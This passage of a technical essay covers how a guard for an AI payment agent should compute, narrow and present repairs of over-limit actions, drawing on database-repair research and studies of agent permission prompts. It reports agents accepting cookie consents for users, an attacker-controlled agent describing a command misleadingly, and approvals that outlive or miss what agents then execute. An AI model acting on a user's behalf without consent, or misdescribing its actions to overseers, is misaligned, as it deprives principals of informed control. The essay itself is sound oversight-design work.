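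The certain part also depends on which operations count. If the guard may lower amounts, and the smallest correction changes the fewest of them, each repair cuts the payment on one invoice by $2,000. Every repair then pays at least $3,000 of A, $2,000 of B and $1,000 of C. The guard could send this $6,000 immediately and still leave every repair available. Each invoice would have $2,000 outstanding, and the $4,000 left under the limit would settle any two of them. However, this takes five payments instead of three, and Acme would have to match the partial payments to its invoices. It would only be worth doing if waiting for the principal's answer would cause serious problems.

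### One table for all the repairs

A long list of repairs is hard to read, and with value changes the list can be infinite, as it is for the table of cars. Wijsen summarises all the repairs of that table in a single one, called the nucleus:

| Model | Version | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| x | luxury | u |
| x | standard | v |
| sedan | standard | w |

The letters stand for unknown values, and x has the same value in both rows. So in every repair, some model comes in both a luxury and a standard version, and there is a standard sedan. To find the certain answers to a question, the database runs it on the nucleus and discards any answer that contains a letter. Asking for all versions returns "luxury" and "standard". Asking for versions in the lower price range returns no answers, because no row has a definite price range.

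Wijsen proves that this works for questions that look for a pattern of rows, if the constraints belong to a broad class called full dependencies. The nucleus can be hard to compute, and the database has to recompute it whenever the data change.

The nucleus also can't express counts or totals. For the three invoice repairs, it would be a single row in which Acme receives an unknown amount today for an unknown invoice. That row would omit that two invoices go out, totaling at least $7,000. A sentence is a better summary for a person: "Two of the three invoices will go out today, and one has to wait."

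### Leaving a blank

Sometimes repairs differ only in a value that the data doesn't determine. Caroprese, Trubitsyna and colleagues leave such a value blank in *The View-Update Problem for Indefinite Databases* (2012). They study views, which are tables that a database computes from its stored tables. When a user asks for a change to a view, many different changes to the stored tables would often produce it.

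Caroprese and colleagues' first example uses only letters, but it can be read as a purchasing system. One stored table links invoice a to supplier b. A second table, still empty, records payments, each with an invoice, a supplier and an account. The view lists every invoice that appears in both tables with the same supplier. Adding a payment (a, b, z) makes invoice a appear in the view, and z can be any account, so there are as many repairs as accounts. Caroprese and colleagues replace all of these repairs with (a, b, ⊥), where ⊥ is a null that stands for an unknown value.

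Some arbitrary choices remain even with the null. One could also link invoice a to a different supplier, c, and add a payment to c. Caroprese and colleagues therefore call a definite value arbitrary if another value could replace it and still produce the requested change. A constrained repair introduces no new values and contains no arbitrary ones. Supplier c is arbitrary because any other supplier would do just as well, so (a, b, ⊥) is the only constrained repair.

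The same situation can arise when an agent leaves out the cost-centre code that every payment needs. Any valid code would satisfy the rule, but a guard that picked the first one on the list would charge the payment to an arbitrary department. If the guard leaves the code blank instead, the blank field shows exactly what to ask the user: "Which cost centre should this go to?"

Blanks have limits too. Caroprese and colleagues use a single null, as the database language SQL does, so two blanks can't express that two unknown values are equal. If a flight and a hotel must have the same date, leaving both dates blank would allow them to differ. They also accept that the user may still have to choose between repairs. With the invoices, a blank gives "postpone invoice ⊥", which is compact but still leaves the user to choose which invoice to postpone.

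### Asking once, in advance

If the same choice comes up repeatedly, it makes sense to settle it beforehand. *Choosing a View Update Translator by Dialog at View Definition Time* (Keller, 1986) proposes asking, when someone defines a database view, how to carry out changes to it.

Suppose a view lists the employees who play for the company's baseball team, and a manager deletes a player from it. The database could delete the person's employee record, or it could just change the entry for their team. Either way, the person disappears from the view. Keller first rules out needlessly complicated ways of making a change, such as altering the same row twice. The system then asks the database administrator a series of questions. For deletions, they are roughly:

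1. May users delete rows from this view at all?
2. Should a deletion remove the stored row, or change it so that it no longer belongs in the view?
3. If it should change the row, which column should it change?
4. If several new values would work, which one should it use?

The questions depend on the earlier answers and on the structure of the database. For example, the system skips the second question if removing the stored row is the only option. It saves the answers with the view and applies them to every later change. Users may still need to confirm side effects, since changing one row of a view can alter others. *Tailor, A Tool for Updating Views* (1988) describes a later system that asks the administrator some questions in advance and asks the user others at the time of the change.

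A guard could ask a similar question when the principal sets the daily limit: "If a supplier's invoices exceed this limit, which should wait: the largest, the smallest or the one due last?" Keller points out that the effort is worthwhile for views that people define once and use many times. By the same reasoning, the question is more useful to a company that pays Acme every week than to someone planning a single trip. An answer given in advance can also be wrong for an unusual case. Yan cites an analysis of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, which found that permissions set in advance may not fit later situations. The principal should therefore be able to answer "ask me each time".

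### Asking the most valuable question first

When there are thousands of possible corrections, nobody can review them all. Yakout, Elmagarmid and colleagues (2011), in *Guided Data Repair*, sort suggested changes into groups and show the user the most valuable group first. They estimate the value of a group c as

E[g(c)] = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ · (vᵢ − vᵢⱼ) / sᵢⱼ.

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule i, and pⱼ is the estimated probability that the user will confirm change j. Rule i now has vᵢ violations. After change j, it would have vᵢⱼ violations, and sᵢⱼ rows would satisfy it.

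In one example, four customers break the rule that postcode 46360 belongs to Michigan City, Indiana. The system suggests changing the city for three of them, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Each change would reduce the violations from four to three and leave one row that satisfies the rule. The rule has a weight of 4/8, so the value of the group of three suggestions is 4/8 × (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 1.05.

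The system also uses the answers to train a model made of ten decision trees. Within a group, it first shows the user the changes that are hardest to predict, measured by how much the trees' predictions differ. Once the user is satisfied with the predictions, the system uses them to decide the rest.

Yakout and colleagues tested the system on two real datasets of about 20,000 records each. After about 1,000 answers, equal to 20% of the number of faulty rows in the first dataset and 30% in the second, it had achieved about 90% and 94% of the possible improvement. The guided system matched a fully automatic method with about 10% of the effort. Ranking groups by estimated value worked better than ranking them by size or at random, but the advantage was smaller in the second dataset.

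The tests simulated the user with a program that looked up the correct answers, so they didn't account for user fatigue or mistakes. They also measured improvement by how well the data satisfied the rules, which only indirectly reflects how many values are correct.

The formula can't rank the corrections for Acme, because all of them remove the only violation. But we can still compare questions by how much an answer would help. For the invoices, that means asking the question whose answer would rule out the most options.

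### A procedure for the invoices

Together, these ideas suggest a procedure for a guard, though it is untested:

1. Compute all the repairs. (LeanGuard stops at the first edit it can prove, which would hide the others.)
2. Remove any repair that is no better than another in any respect the principal cares about, and worse in at least one.
3. Group repairs that differ only in ways the principal doesn't care about.
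4. State the constraint and what each remaining option would lose.
5. Ask the question that separates the most options.

If no invoice is split, constraint 2 leaves three pairs to choose from. No pair exceeds the $10,000 cap on a single payment, so the guard can send each pair as one transfer or two, which makes six options.

In the second step, the guard can't remove {B, C} for paying the least money unless the principal has said that only the amount matters. Suppose the records show that A is due today, B earns a 2% discount if Acme receives the money today, and C is six days overdue. Each pair then avoids a loss that another pair would incur, so the guard keeps all three. In the third step, the guard merges the two ways of sending each pair, assuming the bank charges no fee, which leaves three options.

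To compare questions, suppose a question divides n equally likely options into groups of sizes n₁, …, nₖ. The expected number of options left after the answer is

(n₁² + … + nₖ²) / n.

"Does C have to go out today?" divides the three options into groups of two and one, so an average of 5/3 remain, and the guard will often need a second question. "Which invoice can wait?" leaves exactly one. The message could read:

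> Acme's three invoices come to $12,000, but your limit is $10,000 per supplier per day. None has been paid yet. Which invoice can wait until tomorrow?
>
> - Invoice A ($5,000) is due today, so it would be one day late.
> - Invoice B ($4,000) would lose its $80 discount.
> - Invoice C ($3,000) is six days overdue and would be seven days overdue tomorrow.
>
> The system will pay the other two today. You can also hold all three, or raise today's limit by $2,000.

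The message offers to raise the limit only because the principal owns it in this example.

The grouping step matters more when there are many options. Suppose a trip has 12 permitted plans, with two possible dates, three hotels and two seats. If the principal only cares about the date, the guard should first treat plans with the same date as one option. It then only needs to ask about the date, and can choose the hotel and seat itself. Without grouping, asking about the hotel would seem better, because the answer leaves four plans instead of the six left by asking about the date.

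### Will the principal read the message?

Many people approve requests without reading them. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to support its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

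*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of the reports, the agent acted without prompting the user, often because the user had turned prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Showing the effect directly addresses the second problem. For example, "Invoice B waits, and you lose $80" is easier to judge than a payment instruction with four arguments.

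Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because people pay more attention when they have something to judge, or because plans need changing more often than single commands do. If attention is the reason, a choice between invoices may get more thought than a request for approval. The user also can't answer such a choice by clicking "yes", although a tired person can still click the first option on the list.

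The order of the options may therefore matter, and so may a preselected answer. There seems to be little direct evidence on this for people who supervise agents, but *Let the Agent Do It?* cites earlier research in which the presentation of browser warnings and security dialogs affected how people responded. It seems safest for the guard not to preselect an answer, and to sort the options by a visible rule, such as the invoice number or due date. Yan took a similar precaution in the study of permission policies, where the prompts described each action without recommending approval.

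People turn off questions when they get too many. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A guard should ask only when the answer would change something the principal cares about. For example, it shouldn't interrupt to ask whether A and B should go out as one transfer or two.

A question can also come too late to be useful. If the agent has already paid B and C when the guard detects the problem, only $3,000 remains under the limit, so A has to wait, whatever the principal prefers. The guard needs to check all three invoices before the agent makes the first payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* also mentions a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps during a task to confirming everything at the end.

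Asking about each payment separately doesn't solve the problem either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be permitted on its own and still complete something the user has forbidden. It recommends restating what the user wanted and showing the combined consequence of the pending action and the earlier ones. The same advice is useful with a cumulative limit, where the message should show what a payment rules out. After C has gone out, a request to pay $4,000 for B looks harmless, but approving it means that A can't be paid today.

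Finally, the principal may not like any of the options. Based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. If the principal says "stop paying Acme until I've spoken to them" and the guard treats this as "hold all three today", it will prompt them about the same invoices again tomorrow.

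### When nobody answers

An agent may run for hours while the user is asleep or in a meeting. The guard can then wait, carry out any part of the correction that is certain, or use a default.

As with permission requests, the agent shouldn't answer for the principal. *Invisible Consent* tested web-browsing agents on mock sites that asked for permission to use cookies. Without instructions about privacy, the agents accepted in 84.5% of the 6,169 trials in which they responded to the request. They had other tasks, such as looking up the weather, and accepting is usually the quickest way past a cookie notice. The six models were all from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. But an agent that has to finish a payment run has a similar reason to pick whichever answer lets it continue.

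*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do, in order to decide when an agent needs approval. When several corrections are equally small, the guard should also check whether the choice between them can be undone. A bank transfer is hard to reverse, but if the principal wants to pay all three invoices and the limit resets tomorrow, paying A and C today only delays B by a day.

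A default therefore seems defensible if the principal has already asked for everything it does, if a wrong choice has a small and known cost, and if waiting would probably cost more. The system must also report promptly what it did and what it left out. Here are some invented cases:

| Situation | Without an answer |
|---|---|
| The principal accepts all three invoices, and the limit resets tomorrow | Pay A and C, and report that B waits and the discount is lost |
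| The principal disputes one of the invoices, but the system doesn't know which | Pay none of them |
| Two nonrefundable flights are equally suitable | Book neither, but reserve a seat if that is free |
| An agent may archive 100 files a day and has 120 to archive | Archive the oldest 100, and list the other 20 |

In the first case, making B wait costs a known $80, while the cost of paying A or C later depends on how Acme treats late payments. If Acme charged nothing for a day's delay, postponing A would be cheaper, so the guard should give its reason in the report and let the principal correct the rule.

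The original message can also state the default: "If you don't reply by 3 pm, the system will pay A and C." This gives the principal a chance to object before the system pays. It may also steer them towards that answer, but for an irreversible payment, warning them seems more important than leaving their choice unaffected.

### Approving the exact correction

Once the principal has answered, the system has to carry out exactly that answer. Correction makes this harder because it creates at least two versions of the action, the agent's and the guard's. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) notes that an approval may cover an earlier version of an action, and the action may change after the decision. The guard should therefore finish the correction before it asks for approval.

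Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes a standard called consent integrity, which has four conditions:

1. A trusted program, not the agent, describes the action to the user, and it works from the action itself.
2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go.
3. The agent can't alter the message or answer it.
4. No other action can run under the same approval.

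Weng's main concern is an agent that an attacker controls. In one example, the agent tells the user that it will apply recommended editor settings, but the command downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. An honest agent can also mislead the user if it summarises a payment and the guard then changes the payment.

To meet the fourth condition, Weng's prototype computes a hash, a short code derived from the exact action, and blocks anything with a different hash. It blocked all three swapped actions in the test, which shows that the mechanism works as designed. The test does not show how often such swaps happen.

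Describing an action accurately is harder than checking its code. The prototype flagged 90% of 1,330 harmful commands and let the rest through as harmless. It also marked 87% of 28,798 ordinary commands as impossible to inspect, and each of these would produce a prompt. Trusting more programs would reduce prompts but let more harmful commands through. A payment is much easier to describe because it has only a few fields, all of which a person can understand. Weng did not test whether people understand an accurate description.

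Even approval of the exact call may not be enough. Suppose the principal approves a call to pay all of Acme's open invoices, and a new invoice arrives a minute later. The call hasn't changed, but it would now pay more. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* tested this on 1,377 calls that agents had proposed in four simulated settings. When users approved only a tool, a session or a set of arguments, 7.8% of the proposals had unsafe effects beyond what the users had approved. The paper's own guard, EffectGuard, let none of these effects through. It tries out the action first, asks the user to approve the result and checks again just before running the action.

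Failures of this kind also occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, although nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts it was based on had changed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives an example close to the Acme case. A user approves payment of an invoice, and the company then blocks the supplier. The block cancels the approval under the system the paper proposes.

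LeanGuard and ACG also allow each approval to be used only once. The system in *HGC* (2026) uses up the approval immediately before sending the action, so if the connection to the bank then fails, it can't retry with the same approval and risk paying Acme twice.

Suppose the principal answers that B can wait. The approval then covers paying $5,000 for A and $3,000 for C to Acme's account today. If another agent pays Acme $3,000 before these payments go out, only $7,000 remains under the limit, which is too little for both A and C. The guard has to recompute the repairs, which are now {A} and {B, C}, and ask a new question, because the principal's first answer doesn't settle whether A matters more than C. It shouldn't trim the payments for A and C to $7,000, or switch to B and C because they fit exactly.
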